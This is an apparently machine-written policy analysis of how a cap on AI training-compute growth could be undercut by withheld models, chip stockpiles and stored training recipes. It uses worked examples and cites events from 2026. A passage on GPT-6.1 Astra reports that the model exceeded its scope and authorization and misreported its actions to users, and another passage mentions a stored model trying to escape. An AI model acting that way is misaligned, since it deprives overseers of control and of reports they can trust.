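# Unreleased models, chip stockpiles and unused training recipes under a cap on the growth of AI training compute

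## What a growth cap on training compute limits, and what it leaves uncounted

A growth cap on training compute is a proposed rule for slowing the development of artificial intelligence. It would limit the yearly increase in the computation a developer uses to train new AI models. A developer could still train a bigger model every year, but only by a fixed factor. The cap is one of the proposals for "pacing" AI, meaning slowing its progress without halting it, that drew much attention in 2026.

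A cap on the growth of training compute limits only one input to AI progress. A developer could comply and still keep a finished model from the public, buy more chips than its permitted training needs, or improve its training methods in small experiments and wait to use them in a large run. Capability might then build up unseen for some years and arrive quickly once something allowed its release.

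### How compute turns into capability

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers start with random values and run the model over an enormous amount of text and other data. At each step, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. This first stage, pre-training, has usually been by far the largest. In post-training, developers train the same model further on narrower material, such as examples of good answers or tasks on which the model's attempts are scored. They save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, along the way. Running a trained model to answer a question is called inference, and it does not change the parameters.

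Training compute is the total number of computer operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. For language models, a common approximation is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. There is less agreement on what to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, notes that most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run and omit test runs and post-training. The European Union's AI Act counts every activity meant to raise a model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The definition matters under a cap because developers can do unlimited amounts of whatever it omits.

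Regulators care about training compute because it has tracked what models can do. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, in which a model's error on text it has not seen falls as training compute grows, with data and parameters to match. Real-world abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Still, Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps the main public database of AI models, attributes about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to greater scale and regards compute as the best available predictor of broad capability. It found that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year between 2010 and May 2024.

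The remaining third of the improvement came from better methods. A training recipe is the combination of architecture, data, settings, code and training environments that turns a given amount of compute into a model, and a better recipe gets the same result from fewer operations. To put both sources of progress on one scale, researchers use effective compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for instance, models it as training compute multiplied by an algorithmic factor:

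effective compute = training compute × recipe efficiency

where efficiency is 1 for some fixed starting recipe. A run of 10^26 FLOP with a recipe three times as efficient as the starting one therefore counts as 3 × 10^26. A growth cap on training compute restrains the first factor in this product and has no direct hold on the second.

### Limiting growth instead of level

A ceiling on training compute would be a simpler rule. Miotti (2023) proposed one in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. A ceiling stops the largest runs outright, which appeals to people who think the next generation of models may be catastrophic but is also why others will not sign up to it. A growth cap allows training runs to keep getting bigger, but is meant to lengthen the time between generations. Developers can plan around it, users keep getting better products, and the people who test models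 and write rules for them have longer to work on each generation.

Improving recipes weaken both fixed compute thresholds and growth caps. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, and concludes that regulators would have to keep lowering any fixed threshold. The problem is worse under a growth cap, because the permitted compute also rises.

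The clearest worked-out example of a growth cap is Cleo Nardo's *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (2023), which proposes that humanity keep the growth of training compute below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the limit is about 58% a year. Nardo modelled the target on the Paris climate agreement's 2°C target and deliberately attached no policy or single justification, arguing that people who disagree about both can unite around a clear number.

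The post gives reasons for thinking a cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year tolerable. It matches the growth rate before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning. Training runs would grow 100,000-fold in 25 years, compared with ten years at the 0.5 OOMs a year that Nardo took as the current trend. Nardo also argued that faster growth would bring little economic benefit, because an economy needs something like five to ten years to absorb a shock on the scale of ChatGPT. The proposed slowdown is steeper than Nardo supposed if training compute grows 4 to 5 times a year, as Epoch AI later estimated. One year's growth at a factor of 5 would take nearly three and a half years under the cap, which allows a factor of about 1.6 a year.

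The starting point matters as much as the rate. Nardo fixed the line at 10^24 FLOP on 1 January 2022, so that the limit in year Y is

10^(24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)) FLOP.

Nardo chose that date because it had already passed. If the baseline were the day of the negotiation, anyone who wanted a looser limit would gain by stalling. But a past baseline puts existing models over the limit. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, for which Nardo used an estimate of 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the formula would not have allowed a model of that size until March 2029. The largest training run now known, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, some 80 times Nardo's limit for 2026. The formula would not allow a run that large until the middle of 2035. One commenter on the post objected that a backdated baseline was unlikely to be adopted, since every developer without a GPT-4 of its own would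 have to accept second-class status until 2029. This seems right as a prediction about bargaining, and any cap governments adopt now would probably start from current levels.

One detail of Nardo's scheme that bears on storage is the proxy suggested for measuring compliance, the "effective training footprint", which rises when recipes improve. If a major innovation divides the compute required by some factor, the footprint of any model that uses it is multiplied by the same factor. With recipes improving threefold a year, applying this measure strictly would force raw training compute to fall by almost half every year. Nardo kept the measure out of the target itself, and a cap in raw FLOP is far looser.

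Nardo noted that the target, a doubling every 18 months, outpaces Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, so permitted training compute would grow faster than chips improve. But developers also buy more chips. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year from 2019 to late 2024, which is a doubling every ten months. At that rate, permitted training compute would fall steadily further behind installed hardware.

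Some readers of the post warned of a "compute overhang", the gap between the capability developers have and the capability they could quickly reach if they wished and were allowed to. Epoch AI describes a possible historical example. Between 2010 and 2018, machine-learning experiments were small relative to the computers available. Once developers saw that larger runs were worthwhile, training compute grew rapidly until, somewhere beyond 10^22 FLOP, it needed dedicated clusters and growth slowed. Epoch AI is not confident of this explanation, and people disagree about how much danger an overhang adds.

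### No such cap appears to be in force

Some laws already use training compute to decide which developers take on extra duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting duties at 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats such thresholds as a filter for picking out models for further scrutiny. A developer that meets the duties may exceed the threshold by any amount, as often as it likes.

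The agreements of 2026 do not limit growth either. In September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* says the accord does not legally compel any of them to change its behavior. The milestones in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* concern board committees, external auditors and internal controls, with no mention of compute. Earlier that month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for limits on the "rate of unchecked AI progress" in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Trump rejected a slowdown within days, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*. If companies tried to agree on a limit among themselves, Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns, US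 antitrust law could treat the deal as competitors restricting output.

The more detailed recent proposals mostly regulate something other than growth. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers, or restricting them to models at least nine months old for AI research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of compute that goes to capabilities research and estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. A limit on shares of compute restricts research sharply from the first day, then lets research compute grow as fast as the company's stock of chips. A growth cap may restrict a developer only slightly in its first year, but it tightens relative to the hardware every year after that.

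### What counts as stored capability

Not everything a growth cap fails to count is a store. Something is stored capability, or de facto banking, when it meets three conditions:

1. The developer gained it within the rules.
2. It keeps its value into a later period.
3. The developer can then turn it into capability faster than the authors of the cap intended.

The first condition separates storage from cheating. A secret training run may well produce a burst (a rapid rise in capability, much larger than one period's growth under the cap), but the remedy for that is better inspection. Inspectors who find a warehouse of legally bought chips have no violation to report. The second condition is a matter of degree, because chips age and models fall behind newer ones. The third is the hardest to apply, because a cap on compute sets no target for capability. A workable reading is the pace at which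 a developer would advance if it spent each year's allowance using its best recipe and released the result.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an international pause in which two countries stop advancing AI capability while their installed compute keeps doubling every six months, which the agreement permits. If the trailing country broke the agreement by secretly resuming work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After 24 months of full compliance, it would need only 5.74 months because of the hardware it had lawfully added, although the gap in capability would not have changed. The numbers come from an illustrative scenario with assumed growth rates, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

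Three harder cases help to clarify the boundary. The first is formal banking, in which the rule itself lets a developer carry an unused allowance into the next year, as some emissions-trading schemes do with permits. The saved allowance is lawful and keeps its value, but it fails the third condition because the rule-makers chose to permit its later use and can see from their own records how large that use might be. It could still cause a burst, which they can prevent by setting an expiry date on saved allowances, though this would not affect stockpiled chips.

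If a developer finds a training recipe that is twice as efficient and uses it in this year's main run, capability rises by more than the growth in compute alone would produce. Critics can fairly object that the cap doesn't count this extra growth, but it arrives as discoveries are made, and none of it is stored for a later period. If the developer makes the discovery after it has used up its compute allowance, or chooses to hold it back, the recipe becomes a store until a full-scale run uses it.

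Chips that serve customers are the hardest to classify, because they look fully used but can be reassigned. In Gan's model, and largely in practice, inference, capability research and safety research share the same chips, and a developer can move a chip between these jobs far faster than it can build a data center. A chip serving customers therefore counts as stored capability to the extent that its owner could reassign it, at the cost of the lost revenue. While the cap holds, the owner may reassign it only to work the cap does not count. The owner could use it for large training runs only if the cap loosened, lapsed or failed.

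### An example rule

Estimating the size of these stores requires a specific rule. The rule below is an invented example, and all its numbers are assumptions.

A developer may use 10^27 FLOP for training in year 0. This allowance grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, and any part unused at the end of a year lapses, so the developer cannot formally bank it. Every training run above 10^25 FLOP, including post-training, counts against the allowance. Smaller experiments and inference do not count, and the rule does not limit how many chips a developer owns or when it releases a model. Three further assumptions describe the developer: its installed compute grows by a factor of 2.3 each year, the efficiency of its recipes grows by a factor of 3 each year, and the year-0 allowance equals 20% of what its chips can compute in that year.

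| Year | Training allowance (10^27 FLOP) | Yearly computing capacity (10^27 FLOP) | Recipe efficiency (year 0 = 1) | Effective compute of the full allowance (10^27 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 11.5 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 26.5 | 9 | 23 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 61 | 27 | 111 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 322 | 243 | 2,550 |

The last column shows how much effective compute can still grow each year under the cap, even when nobody stores anything. Without the cap, training compute growing 5 times a year and recipes improving 3 times a year would raise effective compute 15-fold annually. With the cap, effective compute grows 4.8-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, the cap reduces annual growth in training compute by about 70%, but in effective compute by only about 40%.

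Two comparisons help show how realistic the inputs are. The starting allowance is about twice the compute of Grok 4, though it has to cover a whole year of large runs. In *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether anyone would train a single model with 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, which was then an open question.

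The growth figure for installed compute is cautious. Juniewicz and You (2026), in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found that new capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and the leading developers' compute has grown faster than the world's as a whole. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025.

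The 20% share is harder to estimate. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development, and in 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. If both patterns hold together, final runs take less than a quarter of the total. The example rule also counts any experiment above 10^25 FLOP, which raises the share somewhat, so 20% is plausible for a developer with a capacity of 5 × 10^27 FLOP a year. That capacity is modest by now. It corresponds to around 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed, about what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2024. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, and an allowance of 10^27 FLOP would be only about 5% of its capacity. The example therefore understates the biggest developers' spare hardware,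 unless the rule gave them a bigger allowance.

Recipe efficiency is the least certain of the inputs. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses the same factor of 3 a year for pre-training, which is the bottom of the range in *The Closing Window*. A cap might also slow this progress, because researchers need compute to test ideas; in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, experimental compute is the only input that drives progress in recipes. The example rule leaves most of that compute unrestricted. Its 10^25 FLOP exemption is a hundredth of the year-0 allowance, and the 80% of capacity outside the allowance would be enough for up to 400 experiments of that size in the first year if the developer served no customers. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much compute past innovations had needed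 and judged that caps alone would probably not slow such work dramatically. It projected that by 2028 the median innovation that needs substantial compute would take about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the exemption. Assuming that recipe efficiency still grows by a factor of 3 a year under the cap therefore looks reasonable for the first few years, but more doubtful later if good experiments have to keep growing with the models they are meant to improve.

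## Finished models kept back from release

Under the example rule, a developer trains a larger model every year and has no duty to disclose it. It can test the model and use it inside the company without telling anyone. The developer can build up a reserve of unreleased models this way without buying extra chips or discovering a better training recipe. But releasing a model only changes who can use it, so how much capability counts as held in reserve depends on whose capability the cap was meant to slow.

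### Existing capability and released capability

Existing capability is what the best model anywhere can do, including models that only their developers can run. Released capability is what the best publicly available model can do. If developers release every model as soon as they finish it, the two are almost equal. If the leading developer holds a model back, existing capability rises when the model is finished. Released capability stays where it was until the release and then jumps, even though the model itself has not changed.

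On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not then planning to release to the public. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) compares its scores with those of public models. Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. The best public model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 57.7%, about 20 points lower. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 53.4%.

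Other tests showed much smaller gaps. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and Opus 4.6 only 42.3%, but GPT-5.4 had already reached 95.2%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was within a fifth of a point of Mythos Preview on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures come from Anthropic's own report, and a test on which several models score above 90% cannot show a large gap. Even so, withholding a model creates a gap between existing and released capability only where no rival has released a model as good.

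### Three years of growth in one release

Suppose a developer under the example rule spends each year's whole allowance on one model. It releases the year-0 model, withholds the next two, and releases again in year 3. For now, this example ignores other developers.

| Year | Training compute of that year's model (10^27 FLOP) | Effective compute of the best existing model (10^27 FLOP) | Effective compute of the best public model (10^27 FLOP) |
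|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 23 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 111 | 111 |

In year 3 the public moves in one step to a model with about 4.1 times the training compute (1.6^3) and about 110 times the effective compute (4.8^3) of the previous public model. Annual releases would have reached the same point in three steps, each multiplying effective compute by 4.8.

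A release uses no training compute, so the cap does not restrict when a developer can release a model, though other rules may. ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, an interview about how Beijing might respond to a model as capable as Mythos, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball describing American practice in 2026 as a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime for frontier models". The host also recalls the Trump administration taking one of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable, offline. A government with that kind of influence could space out releases, but its power to do so would not come from the growth cap.

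Most of the 110-fold jump comes from the new year-3 model rather than from stored models. The developer trains that model with year 3's allowance and recipe, and could have done so even if it had released the two earlier models on time. If it instead released the year-2 model on the first day of year 3, before training anything new, the public would see a 23-fold jump, all of it from a stored model. In both cases, existing capability follows the same path as it would have with annual releases.

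Whether a withheld model counts as stored capability depends on the purpose of the cap. One of Cleo Nardo's arguments for the 0.2 OOMs target was that economies need time to absorb each advance. That argument concerns released capability, and releasing three years of growth in one day would defeat much of the cap's purpose. Someone worried about theft or loss of control should watch existing capability instead. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes on AI risk, makes this point about safety checks that begin only when a model is close to dangerous, because by then the model exists and hackers could steal it, or it might try to escape. On this view, the year-1 and year-2 models were dangerous when the developer finished them, and releasing them mainly increases the number of people who could misuse them.

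### Two models held back in 2026

Developers held back at least two notable models in 2026. They were not trying to get around a growth cap, since none was in force, but the cases are evidence of how long developers wait to release a model, why they wait, and what they do with it in the meantime.

Claude Mythos is the better documented case. Dario Amodei gave the dates in an October reply to a critic on X, reported in Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). He said Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense had access. The term "Mythos-class" doesn't specify whether the public received the February model or a later version.

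According to R&D World, a shortage of chips for running models probably shaped the decision, along with safety. In the weeks around the announcement, OpenAI closed its video service Sora, saying it needed the chips for other work, and Anthropic stopped customers from using their subscriptions with outside agent software. If this is right, a developer's chip supply limits how suddenly it can release a large stored model, because serving the public takes far more chips than serving a few partners.

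Anthropic's staff were certainly running Mythos before the public could. Shortly before the official announcement, after a leak had revealed the model, thezvi's *AI #162* described the company as "sitting on" it. It is less clear how much Anthropic used Mythos to build later models. In November Amodei said the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next, according to Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic. That promise would make no difference unless Anthropic would otherwise have started sooner, so it seems likely that the company used Mythos for development.

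OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release, and the company confirmed it. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also sometimes gave users an inaccurate account of what it had done. But it wrote better than its predecessor and had more success at multi-step tasks, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the *Journal*'s report.

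InfoCity reports that OpenAI expects to put the base of GPT-6.1 Astra through further rounds of reinforcement learning and build new GPT-6 models from it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* also reports that OpenAI is continuing to refine the underlying model. The known internal uses are therefore testing and further training. The reports do not establish that OpenAI's staff used the model for everyday work, though the company's standards may have allowed that, since a model could be safe enough for internal use without meeting the standard for release. In Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain says that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" for what it ships to users.

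Developers kept releasing other models during these holds. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Tech Trenches recounts that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and by the end of the month was holding back some newer models until it had better filters against misuse. Anyone judging existing capability by released products would have missed the models being held back. The public learned of Mythos through a leak and of GPT-6.1 Astra through a newspaper, and under a growth cap a developer would have no more reason than before to announce a model it was saving.

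The models were held back for a short time compared with the worked example. At 4.8-fold growth a year, a four-month hold is enough to put the best existing model about 1.7 times ahead of the best public one in effective compute.

### What a model can gain while it waits

A developer can train a stored model further, give it more computation when it runs, connect it to better tools, or use it to help make the next model. The example rule counts only some of these activities.

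Post-training is the best-studied route. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed ways of improving a model after its initial training and converted each into a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques were worth more than a factor of 5, and some more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training run. The techniques helped with different tasks, so one cannot multiply their gains together. The models of that period were also much weaker than today's. Still, the review is historical evidence that a finished model can have a good deal of unused capability.

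The example rule exempts runs up to 10^25 FLOP, which is 1% of the year-0 model's training compute. Fine-tuning that uses as little compute as Davidson and colleagues found would therefore mostly go uncounted. A long program of reinforcement learning could use far more compute and would use up allowance. But the rule as written counts each run separately, so a developer could carry out ten runs of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, each starting from the checkpoint where the last one stopped, and add 9 × 10^25 FLOP to a model without using any allowance.

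A developer can also use a checkpoint to carry computation from one year to the next, even though unused allowance lapses under the rule. Suppose the developer uses four years' allowances on a single model, resuming training from the saved checkpoint each year. By the end of year 3, the model has been trained with 1.0 + 1.6 + 2.6 + 4.1 = 9.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 2.3 times year 3's allowance.

The advantage is much smaller in effective compute, because the developer spent the early allowances using recipes that are now out of date. If the yearly contributions add up, the total is 1 + 4.8 + 23 + 111, or about 140 × 10^27 FLOP, compared with 111 × 10^27 for a fresh model, a gain of about a quarter. The real gain is probably smaller, since an old architecture may not benefit fully from a new recipe. This kind of banking would matter more if recipes improved more slowly. It also does not depend on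 secrecy, because a developer can keep training a model it has already released.

A developer can get better results from a finished model without more training by using more compute for inference. It can let the model reason for longer, make more attempts at a task, or work under a looser time limit, and none of this counts under the example rule. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, Mythos Preview scored 82.0% under the standard time limit and 92.1% with an extended one, so its failure rate fell by more than half. GPT-5.4 rose only from 75.1% to 75.3% with extra time. More time helps only if the model was running out of it, so a developer could not count on the same gain from every stored model.

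Tools had a more consistent effect in the same set of results. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, tools raised Mythos Preview's score from 56.8% to 64.7% and the older Opus 4.6's score from 40.0% to 53.1%. The gain for Opus 4.6 closed more than three-quarters of its gap with Mythos Preview's score without tools. On CharXiv, which tests reasoning about scientific charts, tools closed about 70% of the equivalent gap. These results compare scores with and without tools at the time of testing, so they do not measure how much any model improved while in storage. They suggest, however, that a year of better tools could improve a stored model a lot. None of that improvement would count under the example rule unless the developer needed a large training run to teach the model to use the tools.

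A withheld model can also raise the capability of its successor. In distillation, a large "teacher" model produces material for training another model, the "student", which is usually smaller and faster. Running the teacher is inference, so it does not count under the example rule, but training the student does if the run is above 10^25 FLOP. The best estimates of how much a teacher helps come from Chinese developers learning from American models. The American think tank IFP puts the benefit at about 6.5 months of progress, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. A developer using its own model as the teacher has better access because it can read all of the model's reasoning. But the estimate is for followers catching up with a stronger teacher, and a student meant to surpass its teacher may gain less.

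Earlier models can also help with other parts of the work. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as its first model trained with substantial help from earlier models. Such help mostly improves the training recipe, so how much AI systems can speed up AI research matters more for the store of unused recipes than for the store of withheld models. But a withheld model can do this work all year with no outside users, and the example rule would count its running time as inference, which is exempt.

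None of these gains requires withholding, because a developer can improve a released model in the same ways. If the developer withholds the model, the public sees the gains all at once on the day of release rather than through a series of updates, and they add to the new model's improvement over the previous one.

### How a withheld model loses value

A stored model also falls behind as other developers advance, and the most useful measure of this is how long rivals take to catch up. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months. Epoch AI dates each model by its public release. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend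 to release theirs quickly. A leading American model therefore has roughly seven to nine months before a Chinese developer matches it, though American rivals are often closer.

Mythos lost its lead at roughly that speed. NDTV Profit's *From Critic To Admirer?* (2026) reports that on 9 July, about five months after Anthropic first had the model, Elon Musk wrote that no company had released one as good as Mythos or Fable. Musk runs a competing developer and had been a critic of Anthropic, which gives his concession some weight, though it is not a measurement. By October, eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos and four months after the general release, Anthropic itself was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at one skill, exploiting software flaws. ChinaTalk's interview cites a forecast from the think tank IAPS that a full match would come in February 2027, a year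 after Anthropic first had the model.

Amodei judged that the hold had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company's approach to safety has meant giving up revenue and parts of its lead. Ten leading Chinese competitors launched 16 models in September alone, according to a *Nikkei* count cited in NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On*.

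Competition between developers makes the 110-fold jump in the worked example much less likely. On the assumptions behind the example rule, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year without a cap, so a seven-month lead corresponds to a factor of about 5. If one developer with that lead withholds its models while its rivals keep releasing better ones, the public sees a jump of about 5 times in effective compute when the leader releases its year-3 model. That is roughly one year's growth under the cap. The public would see the full 110-fold jump only if every developer near the front held back for three years. They might do so under a common order or by agreement, but competition for customers gives each of them a reason to release.

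If the cap also bound rivals, a withheld model would stay ahead for longer than it does today, so its owner would lose less by waiting. Rivals now increase their effective compute fivefold in about seven months. Under the cap, their effective compute would grow 4.8-fold a year, and the same increase would take about twelve months. This calculation treats the lead as a fixed distance in effective compute. If followers advance mainly by copying what leaders release, the size of the lead depends on those releases.

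### Whether delaying releases slows progress

The article in ChinaTalk considers how a slowdown in American AI would affect Chinese AI, and it distinguishes two policies. One restricts what developers use, such as compute or AI systems that automate research. The other delays the public release of finished models for safety testing. The article does not count the second as pacing, because it "doesn't slow how fast capabilities grow". Developers continue to train models, each building on the last, while the delay affects only when outsiders get access.

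This applies the distinction between existing and released capability to policy, and it seems right for the leading developer. Anthropic had Mythos in February, regardless of its release date. If a government wanted to slow existing capability but only lengthened release delays, it would get more time for testing, but capability would keep growing at the same rate. If it used delays to supplement a growth cap, it could even make the jump in publicly available capability at the end larger.

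Delaying releases can slow capability growth among developers who learn from released models. ChinaTalk describes Chinese developers as "drafting" behind American ones, like cyclists sheltering behind the rider in front. They distill released models, buy older training data cheaply and copy methods that others have already proved. American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute, which IFP estimates should give them a lead of about 13 months, and distillation closes about half of that lead. If American developers held each model for another six months, Chinese developers would wait six months longer for new models to learn from, and the true gap might not close at all.

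The effect on a withheld model's value could be large. ChinaTalk puts the Chinese lag without any drafting at 13 to 14 months, or a factor of about 20 in effective compute at the uncapped growth rate. That is about two years' growth under the example rule, instead of one. But a single developer could not achieve this just by withholding its own models, since followers would still learn from other developers' releases. Withholding may also add less protection than it used to, because Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have reduced the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%. But users can still see the steps a model takes in a coding task, which can be valuable training material.

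Release delays may also slow an industry as a whole. In 2023 Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk that the period "genuinely slowed things down". He had been asked how far regulation had affected the companies, so he may have meant their products and business more than their research. The delays could also have slowed research by reducing revenue, since a company that cannot sell a model has less money to train the next one. Under a growth cap, lost revenue would matter less to a rich developer, because its compute allowance would be what limited its next training run.

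## Chips bought ahead of need

Chips last for several years, while a withheld model probably loses its lead within one. A growth cap on training compute does not limit how many chips a developer can buy. The developer can also earn money by using the chips to answer customers' questions one month, then use them to train a model the next.

### Compute used and capacity owned

The training allowance is an amount of computation, counted in FLOP. The capacity of a stock of chips is a speed, counted in FLOP per second. One formula links them:

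training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed (FLOP per second) × utilization × time (seconds)

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for a single chip. Utilization is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve on useful work. They lose the rest while waiting for data from memory or other chips and while restarting after faults.

According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days and used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic, and 72 days is 6.2 million seconds. At full speed the chips would have performed about 10^26 FLOP, so utilization was about 40%.

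The share of a chip's peak speed that a developer actually uses depends on the work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. They assume less for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating attempts. Peak speed itself depends on the number format. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches to 8-bit can finish a run in roughly half the time while using the same amount of its compute allowance.

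### How the allowance falls behind the chips

The developer in the example rule starts with the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, these chips can perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, five times the year-0 allowance. If the developer put 80% of them on training, it would use up the allowance in 91 days. The 80% is Epoch AI's rough upper estimate of the share of capacity a company could give to training when it starts a large run.

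By year 5, installed compute has grown by a factor of 2.3^5, or about 64, and the allowance by a factor of 1.6^5, or about 10.5. The allowance now takes up

20% × 10.5 / 64 ≈ 3.3%

of what the chips can compute in a year. With 80% of the chips on training, the developer would use the whole allowance in

365 days × 3.3% / 80% ≈ 15 days.

Those chips would be equivalent to about 20 million H100s, more than the 12 to 16 million that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates were running worldwide at the end of 2025. That is still close to the trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 500 large systems, projected that the leading system in June 2030 would reach 2 × 10^22 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, that single system could also use the year-5 allowance in about 15 days.

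While the cap holds, a developer that can finish a run in 15 days instead of 91 gets no extra training compute, but it can start 76 days later and still finish on the same date. Recipes in the example improve threefold a year, so the later run can use a recipe about 25% more efficient.

The chips matter much more if the cap lapses. In year 5, 80% of the developer's capacity is about 257 × 10^27 FLOP a year, roughly 25 times the allowance. In year 0, the same share would have been 4 times the allowance. Five years of lawful buying have therefore made the possible jump in training compute about six times larger.

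The developer's hardware also limits that jump. If training compute had grown fivefold every year from year 0, it would have reached 3,125 × 10^27 FLOP by year 5, about 12 times what this developer's chips could do. Growth that fast would have run short of hardware even without a cap. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2020 to longer runs, and says developers are unlikely to extend them much beyond a year. The hardware behind those runs grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, barely faster than the total stock of Nvidia chips. After a lapse, the developer could catch up to what its hardware would have allowed without a cap, but not to the old trend line.

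### How fast the stock is growing

The growth factor of 2.3 comes from a 2025 estimate that covers only Nvidia's chips, starting in 2019. Epoch AI's broader and more recent count puts growth in total computing capacity from all the major chip designers at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The newest figure, from Epoch AI's *AI chips* in November 2026, is 2.6-fold growth in compute capacity in a year.

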